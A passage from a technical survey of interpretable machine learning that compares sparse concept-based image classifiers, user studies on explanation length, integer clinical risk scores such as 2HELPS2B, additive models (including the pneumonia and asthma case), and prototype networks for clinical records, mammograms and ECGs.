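| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 74.2% |
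| CHiQPM, QPM's successor | 50 | 5 | 85.3% | 75.3% |

Five features per class are far too few for a frozen network on ImageNet but nearly enough for one whose features can be retrained. Presumably the frozen features are useful mainly in large combinations, since the original layer could use all of them.

Because all classes use the same number of features with equal weight, a reader can compare two classes by comparing two short lists. In one QPM, the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four features and differ only in the one for the head. The reader can therefore predict that the network will be more likely to confuse the two breeds when the head is out of view, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show a Doberman with no visible head that it misclassified as a Rottweiler. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) gives a similar example from a version that trains a small network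 on top of the frozen image network DINOv2. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of five features, and the remaining feature for Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak, which ornithologists also use to tell the two apart.

Such pairs were rare in QPM. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that makes many similar classes share all but one feature. The model can then give a less specific answer when it lacks the evidence to choose between them. In one photograph of a bronzed cowbird, the red eye was barely visible. The model detected the features common to several black birds but not the one for the eye, so it listed those birds instead of naming one species.

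These lists can become long. When they had to contain the right species 95 per cent of the time, they held nine species on average, compared with 2.4 for a standard statistical method that gives no explanation. At 88 per cent, the averages were almost equal, at 1.22 and 1.16 species.

The evidence that these models are interpretable consists mainly of examples and computed scores. One score, contrastiveness, measures how clearly a feature's values separate into "on" and "off", and CHiQPM reaches 99.9 out of 100 on bird images. But a feature with a perfect contrastiveness score can still mean nothing to a person.

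### One feature can have several meanings

If a model has 50 features and uses five per class, each feature is used for an average of 20 bird species, or 100 ImageNet classes. It is hard to think of one visual property that matters equally to a hundred classes. A feature can instead respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. If a feature responds to both striped wings and car grilles, the reader has to understand two things even though the explanation lists only one feature.

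In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tried to count these meanings. For each QPM feature, they took the training images that should activate it and recorded which units in earlier layers were active. They compressed each record to a single number and used a statistical criterion to decide how many clusters the numbers formed. On average, they found 2.6 clusters per feature for birds, 2.4 for cars and 4.9 for ImageNet. The five features of an ImageNet class may therefore have about 25 meanings in total.

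In a test with a known answer, a QPM was trained on birds and cars together. Some features served both, and the method separated the birds from the cars perfectly without information about which was which. Splitting the features also made the model's lists of candidate classes a third shorter on ImageNet, when the lists had to contain the right class 88 per cent of the time. This is convincing evidence that the mixing is real, though the exact number of clusters per feature depends on the method. With other descriptions of the images, it ranged up to 6.9 for birds.

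MonoQPM then assigns each class to the clusters that apply to it. The explanation of each class stays short, but the whole model grows from 50 features to nearly 250 concepts on ImageNet. The clusters also reflect distinctions inside the network, so a person may not recognise them.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite route, starting with a very long list of concepts and using few of them at a time. A sparse autoencoder inserted into an image network rewrites the features at each position in the image as a combination of a few concepts, typically 16 or 32 out of as many as 16,384. The rest of the network receives only this combination, so every prediction depends on the concepts alone. The network uses a special type of layer whose calculation reduces to a weighted sum for any given image, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score,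 and the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's activation. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than three points.

This can make a mistake easier to understand. When the network mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball, concepts such as a ball, jerseys and bare limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports. But an explanation can still be long, because the limit applies to each position and different positions can use different concepts. In another example, the colour yellow accounted for only 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". A few concepts were also active in every image, and deleting them from an early layer made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts encode an average of all images, in which case a reader could not recognise anything in them.

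In a user study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten images that most activated a concept and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. They gave FaCT's concepts much higher ratings than features from the same type of network without the autoencoder. Highlighting the responsible pixels raised the ratings further, by about half a point for concepts from an early layer. The study did not test simulatability or error detection.

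### How many concepts can people use?

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of concepts listed in an explanation. Each concept had a name, such as "bed" or "sink", and a weight. The 125 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw a photograph of a scene and ticked the concepts they could find in it. The screen showed the total weight of the ticked concepts for each of four possible classes, and participants guessed which class the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

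| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Model's class predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the prediction used to measure accuracy was the class that scored highest based on the participant's own ticks. Participants took more time and missed more concepts with longer lists, but the predictions were no less accurate. The extra concepts may have had too little weight to change the answer. The advantage over example photographs was also small compared with the variation in individual scores, which was 20 to 30 points around each average.

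Participants then chose their preferred length from charts showing that longer explanations match the model more often. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts got 82 per cent of the votes in total, and those with 64 got 6 per cent. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay below about 32 concepts, whereas several well-known methods use hundreds.

This limit of 32 is more than four times Miller's seven, but the list stayed on the screen and the computer did the sums, so it is closer to a limit on patience than on memory. The study also doesn't support the rule of five, which Norrenbrock and colleagues derive from Miller's paper. The shortest list participants used had eight concepts, and even then they overlooked more than a quarter of the concepts present. Only about one in eight participants chose a list of four when they had the option.

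### Short scoring sheets of prototypes

PIP-Net combines sparsity with case-based reasoning by basing each class score on a few prototypes. Each prototype is a learned feature that the user comes to understand through example patches. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller explain in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) that PIP-Net treats each feature directly as a map of where a prototype occurs. Unlike ProtoPNet, it stores no prototype vectors. On the bird photographs, PIP-Net used 731 prototypes in total but only 12 per class on average, and its accuracy was 82.0 per cent.

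QPM objects that PIP-Net limits the number of prototypes per class but still has hundreds overall, so a prototype can specialise in a single class. Some had 99 per cent of their total activation on one species. Saying that a bird is a cardinal because the cardinal detector fired explains very little. Forcing classes to share features prevents this specialisation. In experiments, however, people found the shared prototypes of ProtoTree and ProtoPool harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's class-specific ones. A patch that appears in only one species may be a poor general concept but still easy to recognise. It is an open question whether people have the same difficulty with QPM's shared features.

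ProtoSolo uses only one active prototype to classify an image, so its display can't leave out weaker matches that decided the case. But if that one match looks odd, the user has no other match to confirm or contradict the prediction. A red crown alone also can't distinguish two species that share it. When Davoodi and colleagues tested a network with one prototype per class, it stayed accurate although its prototypes hardly resembled what they matched.

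The headless Doberman shows a milder form of the same weakness. Suppose the four shared features add 3.0 to both breeds' scores, and the head adds 0.9 for the Doberman and 0.2 for the other breed. The Doberman wins by 3.9 to 3.2. Without the head, both scores stay near 3.0 and a trivial difference determines the prediction. A longer list could have included the build or the tail as a backup, but the contrast between the breeds would have been less obvious.

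A short list also helps only if the reader can recognise each item, and naming the items doesn't reliably make them recognisable. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a standard method to name 123 units of one network, once with each of two collections of labelled images. The names were very different for 60 of the units, including one that was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. The concepts in an explanation were also often harder for a network to learn than the class they explained. For example, toilets, showers and bathtubs were all harder to detect than bathrooms, so it is doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first finding them.

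Showing the images that most activate a feature avoids giving it a misleading name. It also makes the feature something like a prototype, so readers face the same doubt about what the images have in common.

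## Which constraint suits clinical records?

A short scoring system or an additive model works well for the coded part of a clinical record, such as diagnoses and test results. An additive model gives each feature its own curve, so a reader can find a dangerous error even when the model uses dozens of features. Case-based explanations seem better suited to visit histories and notes, but there is little evidence that they improve clinicians' decisions.

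The parts of a clinical record differ in form. Coded entries fit into columns. Visits form a sequence in which order and timing matter, and one patient may have two visits while another has forty. Notes are free text, often full of abbreviations.

Rudin and colleagues recommend additive models for large sets of medical records, but they also list medical records as raw data. These statements are compatible because the recommendation applies once somebody has turned the records into a table. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used such a table to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It had 3,956 columns, including test results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. One column counted a patient's inpatient visits over the past twelve months. That count is meaningful on its own because it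 combines dated admissions that mean little individually.

Turning a clinical record into a table discards much of the order of events and the wording of the notes. It doesn't correct missing data or biased labels either. Rudin and colleagues warn that in large medical data sets, these problems cause trouble for every method, including additive models.

### Whole-number points

A scoring system is a linear model with few items, whose weights are small whole numbers called points. A doctor can add up the points without a computer and easily work out what would happen if one item changed. Rudin and colleagues note that this is much harder with weights such as 53.2 and −61.8 than with 4 and −6.

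Designers have often fitted an ordinary model first and rounded its weights afterwards. This can ruin the model. If two weights are 5.3 and 6.1 and many others are about 0.3, rounding keeps the two large ones and deletes the rest, which may matter a lot in total. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, search for the best whole-number weights directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, solves

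$$\min_{\lambda} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,\lambda^\top x_i}\right) + C_0\lVert\lambda\rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\lambda\rVert_0 \le R, \;\; \lambda_j \text{ a small whole number}$$

where *x*ᵢ holds patient *i*'s features, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't, λ holds the points and *R* is the largest number of items allowed. The first term is the usual loss for a logistic model, and the second is the L0 penalty. The method uses branch and bound, and it can certify that no other score within the limits fits the training data better. If a certified score still predicts badly, the designers know that their limits are too strict and that a longer search would not help.

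Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of a seizure in critically ill patients. Most of its items describe patterns in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Suppose a woman with a head injury had a seizure last year, and her EEG shows sharp waves recurring at regular intervals on the left side of the brain:

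| Item | Points available | Her EEG or history | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | None | 0 |
| Certain one-sided patterns, or independent discharges on both sides | 1 | Periodic discharges on the left | 1 |
| Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 | Fast activity | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 1.5 per second | 0 |
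| Sporadic epileptiform discharges | 1 | None | 0 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 | One last year | 1 |

Her score is 3, which corresponds to a 50 per cent risk of a seizure. The published risks follow the logistic formula 1/(1 + *e*^(3 − score)), so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the discharges sped up to 2.5 per second, her score would be 4 and her risk 73 per cent. The left-sided pattern affects three of the six items, so the items are less independent than they appear.

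The researchers chose these items partly by hand and partly with the algorithm. They began with 24 candidate variables that were common enough in the data and that earlier work had linked to seizures. They merged variables that carried similar risks and rarely occurred together, and looked for the most informative cut-off for frequency. They then used RiskSLIM to select the items and assign points, based on 5,427 recordings from three hospitals. After comparing models of different sizes, they settled on six items.

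The 2HELPS2B score had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.819, compared with 0.837 for an unrestricted logistic model with 21 variables. The AUC is roughly the chance that a patient who has a seizure scores higher than one who doesn't, and guessing gives 0.5. The calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual risk, was 2.7 percentage points for 2HELPS2B and 2.0 for the unrestricted model.

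The score also held up on 2,111 new patients at six centres. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, report an AUC of 0.804 and a calibration error of 4.0 points. This table compares the predicted risks with the share of patients who had seizures:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
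| Original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| New patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The predicted risk for a score of 2 is 7 points too low in both groups, but the other predictions are close. The 2020 study recommends at least 24 hours of monitoring for patients who score 2 or more in the first hour, and no further monitoring for those who score 0 and have had no seizures. The review *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* describes a later study in which the score had an AUC of 0.85 in 240 patients who had a quick EEG that non-specialists can set up. These studies measured how well the score predicts risk, but did not test whether patients fare better when doctors use it.

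The number of items in a score can understate the work of using it. A doctor may have to check several patterns to decide whether any is faster than 2 per second. Ustun and Rudin's medical partners therefore asked for a version with at most four variables and limits on the number of thresholds to check. It reached an AUC of 0.801, compared with about 0.75 for rounding methods under the same limits. A specialist must also read the EEG before anyone can add the points. The interpretable image networks also compute a simple sum after a difficult recognition step, but in their case the network performs that step instead of a person.

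### One curve for each feature

Points are a crude way to describe an effect that rises and falls. Both a very low and a very high body temperature are dangerous, for example, and a single weight can't express that. An additive model replaces the weights with curves:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability, β₀ sets the average risk, and each function *f*ⱼ depends on one feature, so a reader can plot it as a curve. The optional last sum holds the joint effects of pairs of features, which a reader can plot as coloured maps. Scoring systems are a special case in which every curve has only a few steps, each of whole-number height.

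Caruana and colleagues build their curves from many small decision trees. They first fit all the single-feature curves, then look for pairs of features that explain the remaining error and keep the most useful pairs. They repeat the fitting on random samples of patients to draw error bars around the curves. A neural additive model replaces the trees with one small network per feature. A plot of each network's output against its single input shows everything the network does, so nobody needs to understand its weights.

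In Caruana and colleagues' model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, the curve for age stays near −0.27 until 50 and reaches 0.35 at 86. The difference is 0.62 in log odds, so the odds of death are about 1.9 times as high at 86 as at 50 if everything else is the same. The curve jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the earlier jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the later jump could also be an artefact. A linear model or a neural network that mixes all its inputs would have hidden both jumps.

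### Why pneumonia seemed less deadly for asthmatics

The pneumonia model goes back to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate program that learned readable rules had found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

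Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatics home would have deprived them of the treatment that kept them alive. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct this error, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they received more intensive care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

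Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients. Their additive model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and 10 for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The asthma term was again negative. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which had gone unnoticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more care.

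A doctor could judge the effect of asthma without understanding the other 55 terms because the model kept it separate from them. This did not require sparsity, and a sparse model might even have concealed the problem. If a five-item score left out asthma, nobody would see a suspicious weight, but a patient with asthma would get the same score as anyone else with the same five values, despite having a much higher risk without intensive care.

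The case also shows the limits of rules about the direction of an effect. Ustun and Rudin required that an earlier seizure never lower the predicted risk, and a similar rule for asthma would have prevented this error. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand, whereas a visible curve can reveal a problem nobody expected. This works only if the reader has time to examine the curve and knows enough medicine to notice the problem. The participants who accepted the price of the three-bathroom apartment did so even though they could see the faulty weight.

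Repairing the model is harder than finding the fault. Caruana and colleagues centre every term on zero, so a doctor can delete the asthma term without shifting the average prediction. The model then treats asthma as having no effect on risk, which still understates the danger. Doctors can instead redraw the term to raise the risk, but they can't work out from the data how much to raise it, because few asthmatics went without the extra care.

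The number of terms matters when someone has to check them all. A doctor can scroll through 56 graphs, but the readmission model has 4,456. For that model, Caruana and colleagues show the six terms that add most to each patient's risk. One patient had a predicted risk of 93 per cent, and the top six terms were all drugs, most of them for cancer. Together these terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, which would raise the prediction from the average risk of 8.9 per cent to only 31 per cent. About two thirds of the increase in log-odds therefore came from terms that were not shown. The short list gives a doctor a good idea of why this patient is at risk, but the model itself is still dense.

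### Networks that read a sequence of visits

A table can count visits, but it takes a person to decide which counts to include. RETAIN, which Choi and co-workers introduced in 2016, reads the visits themselves. It turns the codes from each visit into a vector, and two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, go through the history from the latest visit to the earliest. One gives each visit a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The other produces a gate between −1 and 1 for every coordinate of the visit's vector, which can shrink or reverse it. The prediction is a logistic model of the weighted sum:

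$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \mathbf{w}^\top \sum_i \alpha_i \,(\boldsymbol{\beta}_i \odot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

where **v**ᵢ is the vector for visit *i*, αᵢ is the visit's weight, **β**ᵢ holds the gates, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Because a visit's vector is the sum of the vectors for its codes, the total splits exactly into one contribution per code per visit. If a code for fluid in the lungs is worth 2.0 after gating and its visit has a weight of 0.7, it contributes 1.4. A cough worth 0.5 in a visit with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.05.

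These contributions add up to the model's score, but the weights and gates come from recurrent networks that nobody can follow. Deleting the cough could change the weight of every other visit, so the score may change by much more than 0.05. The per-case gates for tabular data have the same weakness. RETAIN isn't sparse either, since every code in a long history contributes something, and a reader will see only the largest contributions.

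ProSeNet, which Ming and co-workers introduced in 2019 for sequences in general, is the case-based counterpart. A recurrent network encodes the whole sequence as one vector **h**, and the model calculates its similarity to each stored prototype **p**ⱼ as exp(−‖**h** − **p**ⱼ‖²). A squared distance of 0.2 gives a similarity of 0.82, and a squared distance of 3 gives 0.05. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these similarities, with no negative weights. As in ProtoPNet, training moves each prototype onto a real training example, which for clinical records would be a past patient's history.

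The comparison covers the whole history at once, so a match doesn't show which visits made two patients alike. A prototype with forty admissions can also be tedious to read. Ming and co-workers offer a way to shorten prototypes to their most important events, which makes them easier to read but doesn't explain the match.

### What is a similar patient?

Anyone can see when two photographs of a wing look alike, but whether two patients are similar depends on the outcome being predicted. Two people with the same type of hip fracture may have very different risks of kidney failure. A network trained to predict one outcome will group patients who are alike in ways that matter for that outcome, so a doctor who expects a general resemblance may find the match odd.

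Missing tests also make it harder to measure how similar patients are. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant that it was either normal or not measured. No recorded value lay between 40 and 120. A simple distance on this column would place a patient with a rate of 20, which is an emergency, closer to the majority coded as 0 than a patient with a rate of 125. Caruana and colleagues noticed the odd coding because the curve for heart rate had a strange shape. A list of nearest neighbours would have made the problem less obvious. A missing test is also informative, since doctors tend not to order blood tests for patients who look well.

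Treatment is the hardest part. If a network showed three earlier asthmatics who had survived pneumonia, they would seem to be good evidence that a new asthmatic could go home. The 46 columns of the pneumonia data contain history, examination, laboratory and X-ray findings, but not the intensive care that explains the survival. Showing the full past records could reveal that care, and might explain the pattern better than a negative curve does. But the network could not match patients on treatment, because the new patient hasn't had any yet.

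Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, used notes written on admission to intensive care to predict whether patients would die in hospital. To find similar patients, they trained a medical language model on the outcome and on general similarity of meaning, turned every note into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. They had no suitable set of patient pairs with agreed similarity to train on. One participant pointed out that doctors describe the same sort of event in different words, such as "cardiac arrest" and "PEA arrest", which could make the method miss similar patients.

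The display contained the three nearest patients with the predicted outcome. If the model predicted survival, all three had survived. Such a display can't show that equally similar patients died, just as neighbours from a single bird species can't show that another species fits better. It was also post-hoc, since one model made the prediction and another selected the patients.

Using a past patient's record as an explanation raises a privacy problem that using a photograph of a sparrow does not. Hou and Wang used MIMIC-III, a research collection of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. Removing names may not be enough in a small town, where a rare disease, an age and an unusual accident can identify someone. A prototype network also needs its stored cases to explain its predictions, so a hospital that shares the network may have to share patients' histories too. If a patient later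 withdraws permission, the designers must replace the prototype and probably adjust the weights. Designers could store averages or invented histories instead, but the user would then lose the assurance that the comparison is with a real patient. 2HELPS2B contains only six items and their points, which reveal practically nothing about any one person.

### What clinicians did with short and full explanations

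Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, gave seven clinicians a program that appeared to diagnose balance disorders. The researchers had written its suggestions in advance, and half of them were wrong. Four participants saw a full explanation, which listed every matching fact from the patient's history, symptoms and examinations. The other three saw only the examination results. Adding up the participants' decisions gives these totals:

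| Explanation | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct suggestions accepted | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 11 of 15 | 12 of 13 | 16 of 28 |
| Short | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 14 of 24 |

Bussone and colleagues conclude that full explanations made people rely too much on the program, while short ones made them rely too much on their own knowledge. The comments fit this account. One participant with full explanations decided, "I guess this thing knows more than me", and accepted a wrong diagnosis. Three of the four people given full explanations trusted the program more afterwards, compared with one of the three given short ones.

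Lage and colleagues' conclusion that short explanations prevented over-reliance is too strong for their data. One person in the full group completed only four cases and accepted all three wrong suggestions among them. Without that person, the groups accepted 8 of 12 and 7 of 12 wrong suggestions, a difference of only one. The short version also left out the patient's history, which many doctors consider most important. Participants assumed that the program ignored the history, so they may have distrusted it for that reason and not because the explanation was short.

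Later work supports the general worry about over-reliance more than it supports any rule about length. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation in clinical decision support. Participants found two kinds easier to understand, but explanations in general could lead people to over-rely on the recommendations. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the related danger that a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice.

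Hou and Wang's study is the most direct test of a similar-patient display, but it measured opinions. They asked 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, to compare similar patients with three other explanations of the predicted risk of death. Two highlighted words in the note, using either the network's attention weights or LIME, which changes the words and measures how the prediction changes. The third was a list of reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4. Fifteen participants liked the written reasons best, and twelve liked LIME best. Similar patients came last for use in clinical practice, but more participants said this display increased their trust than said the same of either kind of highlighting. Seven participants thought it could help with tasks such as diagnosis or planning treatment, while fourteen wanted better explanations, for instance using patients whose main complaint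 was a closer match.

The attention highlights did worst. Twenty-one participants complained that the highlights marked irrelevant words, including "of" and "with". RETAIN applies attention to whole visits and medical codes instead of words, so this result doesn't show that its explanations are poor. But a large attention weight still need not mark anything a clinician would recognise as a reason.

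The explanation participants preferred was also one of the least certain to be faithful, because GPT-4, which generated it, had not made the prediction. Participants could not discover this from the examples, since the researchers had removed any with obviously wrong or irrelevant information. Neither this study nor any other experiment described here tested on patient records whether seeing similar patients helps clinicians notice a wrong prediction. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which stated trust accounted for at most 24 per cent of the variation in how much they relied on a system.

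Clinicians disagree about how much they want to read. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), some wanted more information, while others feared that too much would overload doctors or discourage them from using the tool. Some suggested longer explanations for difficult cases and less experienced doctors. The heart specialists and other staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted a quick overview of each feature's contribution, with more detail on request. One participant in Hou and Wang's study preferred highlights when in a hurry and written reasons when there was more time.

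When doctors in the diagnostic study wrote their own explanations, they often ruled out other diagnoses. They might also list the symptoms that supported a diagnosis and add that the patient was a good example of it, combining a few features with a comparison to a typical case. A display modelled on these explanations would need to include patients with competing diagnoses. Hou and Wang's method leaves them out because it retrieves only patients with the predicted outcome.

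## Which constraint suits medical images and signals?

Case-based reasoning suits medical scans and signals better than a limit on the number of inputs. Scans and signals are raw data, so a single pixel of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) means little, as does a single voltage in an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. But a doctor can look at an earlier patient's tumour or heartbeat and compare it with the new one. A short score can then combine the results of these comparisons.

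Clinicians also differ from the laypeople in most experiments with prototypes. Radiologists, for example, have learned from many typical cases which details of a mass matter, so they are more likely to notice when a match depends on the wrong ones.

But experts don't always agree on what counts as a match. In a large collection of EEGs, two raters agreed on a recording's label only 52 per cent of the time. *Interrater reliability of expert electroencephalographers* attributes most of the variation between experts to different decision thresholds rather than differences in expertise. Two neurologists may agree that a recording resembles a typical seizure and still disagree about whether it is close enough to count as one.

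### Teaching a mammogram model where to look

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) presents a part-prototype network for masses that a radiologist has already found. The network first classifies the edge of the mass, called the margin, as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with thin spikes, which suggest cancer). Doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2 per cent chance of being malignant, so a prediction of 5 per cent leads to the same biopsy as one of 95 per cent. A model that outputs only a probability therefore rarely changes the decision. A doctor would need to see the reasons for a prediction to overrule the usual decision.

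The researchers started with an ordinary ProtoPNet. Its accuracy was high, but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue. The network was judging whether a mass had spikes by comparing tissue that contained no mass. Healthy tissue can help predict the answer because its density is correlated with the patient's age, but a network that relies on such correlations may fail on patients from another hospital.

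Cropping each image tightly around the mass would remove most of this tissue, but may also remove part of the margin. In a preliminary test on public mammograms, a network recognised spiculated margins with an AUC of 0.64 on tight crops and 0.80 when the crops included another 100 pixels on each side.

A radiologist therefore marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, and training penalised prototypes for responding anywhere else:

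$$\text{FineLoss} = \sum_{i \in D'} \left( \sum_{j:\,\text{same margin type}} \lVert \mathbf{m}_i \odot \mathbf{A}_{ij} \rVert + \sum_{j:\,\text{other types}} \lVert \mathbf{S}_{ij} \rVert \right)$$

Here *D*′ is the set of marked images, **S**ᵢⱼ is the map of similarities between image *i* and prototype *j*, and **A**ᵢⱼ is the same map enlarged to the size of the image. The mask **m**ᵢ is 0 at pixels the radiologist marked and 1 elsewhere. Suppose a map has only two pixels, with a similarity of 3 at the marked one and 4 at the other. A prototype of the correct margin type gets a penalty of 4, which falls to zero if the prototype responds only at the marked pixel. A prototype of another margin type gets a penalty of 5, the Euclidean length of the whole map, because it should not respond to this image. For images without detailed marks, the whole area of the mass counts as relevant.

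Barnett and colleagues also changed how the network scores a match. ProtoPNet uses only the most similar patch, but a margin runs all the way around a mass, so their network averages the nine most similar of 196 patches. They compared it with ProtoPNet and with an ordinary network explained by GradCAM, on 78 test images:

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network with GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
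| AUC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Share of strongest response inside the area of the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Share of strongest response inside the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

The ordinary network was nearly as accurate as IAIA-BL, even though more than half of the ordinary network's strongest response fell outside the mass. In tuning experiments, versions of IAIA-BL without the penalty also predicted about as well but responded to the wrong places more often. Measuring accuracy on images from the same hospital therefore can't detect this fault.

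Even with the marks, most of the strongest response lay outside the marked parts of the margin, though nearly all of it was on the mass. The network's labels matched the radiologist's more closely than radiologists' labels matched one another's in earlier studies. But the same radiologist labeled the margins for both training and testing, so the network may have learned that person's habits.

One of the network's mistakes shows why the viewer's expertise matters. It classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed, and the display highlighted a smooth stretch of the margin but not the spikes. A radiologist could see the spikes in the same image and overrule the prediction, but a layperson would see a smooth edge matched with another smooth edge. Whether radiologists catch such errors is unknown, because the researchers left a study with readers to future work.

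A later study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), also compared prototypes with regions that physicians had marked, using mammograms and images of bowel polyps. The mean intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, was 0.25. Two boxes of equal size score 0.25 when they share 40 per cent of their area. The standard deviation was 0.29, larger than the mean, so the overlap must have been close to zero for many prototypes and much higher for others.

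This measure can be too strict. A prototype that lies entirely inside the physician's box and covers a quarter of it also scores 0.25, although it may show exactly the right detail. Barnett and colleagues rejected the measure for mammograms because a prototype only needs to capture part of a margin.

### From the margin to a risk of cancer

IAIA-BL began with five prototypes for each margin type. After the researchers removed four duplicates, 11 remained, few enough for a radiologist to inspect them all. Their similarities to the image produce a score for each margin type, and a short formula turns the three scores into a probability that the mass is malignant:

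$$y = -16c - 10d + 6s, \qquad P(\text{malignant}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y - 155)/100}}$$

The letters *c*, *d* and *s* stand for the circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated scores. A score can be negative because matches with one margin type can count against the others. If a mass scores −8, −4 and 15, then *y* is 258 and the probability is 74 per cent. If the first and last scores are swapped, *y* is −248 and the probability is 1.7 per cent.

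The second result, a predicted risk of 1.7 per cent, is just below the threshold for a biopsy, but the study doesn't justify skipping one. The model's AUC for malignancy was 0.84, which doesn't show whether the predicted risk is accurate. An unrestricted network reached 0.87, and radiologists who estimated the risk with more information reached 0.91. The test included only 75 masses, so the uncertainty around each figure is large.

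Like the scoring systems for clinical records, the formula has only a few whole-number weights. Barnett and colleagues trained it after the margin classifier was finished. Otherwise, the network's cancer predictions could have improved if the "spiculated" score responded to something other than spikes, which would have made the score's name misleading.

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, combine prototypes with short rules to classify images of the digestive tract. They divide an image into 196 patches and rate each patch's similarity to a prototype as low, medium or high. A rule can be as short as "if the similarity to this abnormal prototype is high, the patch is abnormal", and the user can look at the real tissue the prototype represents. The method labels an image abnormal if at least half its patches are abnormal. With an image network trained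 on endoscopy pictures, it came within a few AUC points of less transparent classifiers.

The rules are easy to read, but in the classification tasks the abnormal prototypes may be biased towards the surroundings of the diseased area, which is the fault that the radiologist's marks were meant to prevent. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge this risk, which arises because every patch of an abnormal image is labelled "abnormal", even patches of healthy tissue. For polyps, they had outlines of the diseased area and could label the patches correctly. A rule with one condition may also leave out part of the evidence, because the score for each class averages over all its prototypes.

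### Heartbeats learned without diagnoses

Expert labels are expensive, so in ProtoSSL, Song and colleagues learn prototypes from ECGs before using any diagnoses. The network scores each recording's similarity to 1,000 prototypes. It is trained to produce similar scores for two recordings of the same patient and different scores for recordings of different patients. Another term in the loss keeps the prototypes apart so they don't all capture the same pattern.

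The next step assigns the prototypes to diagnoses using a smaller set of labelled recordings. For each pair of a prototype *k* and a diagnosis *l*, the method calculates

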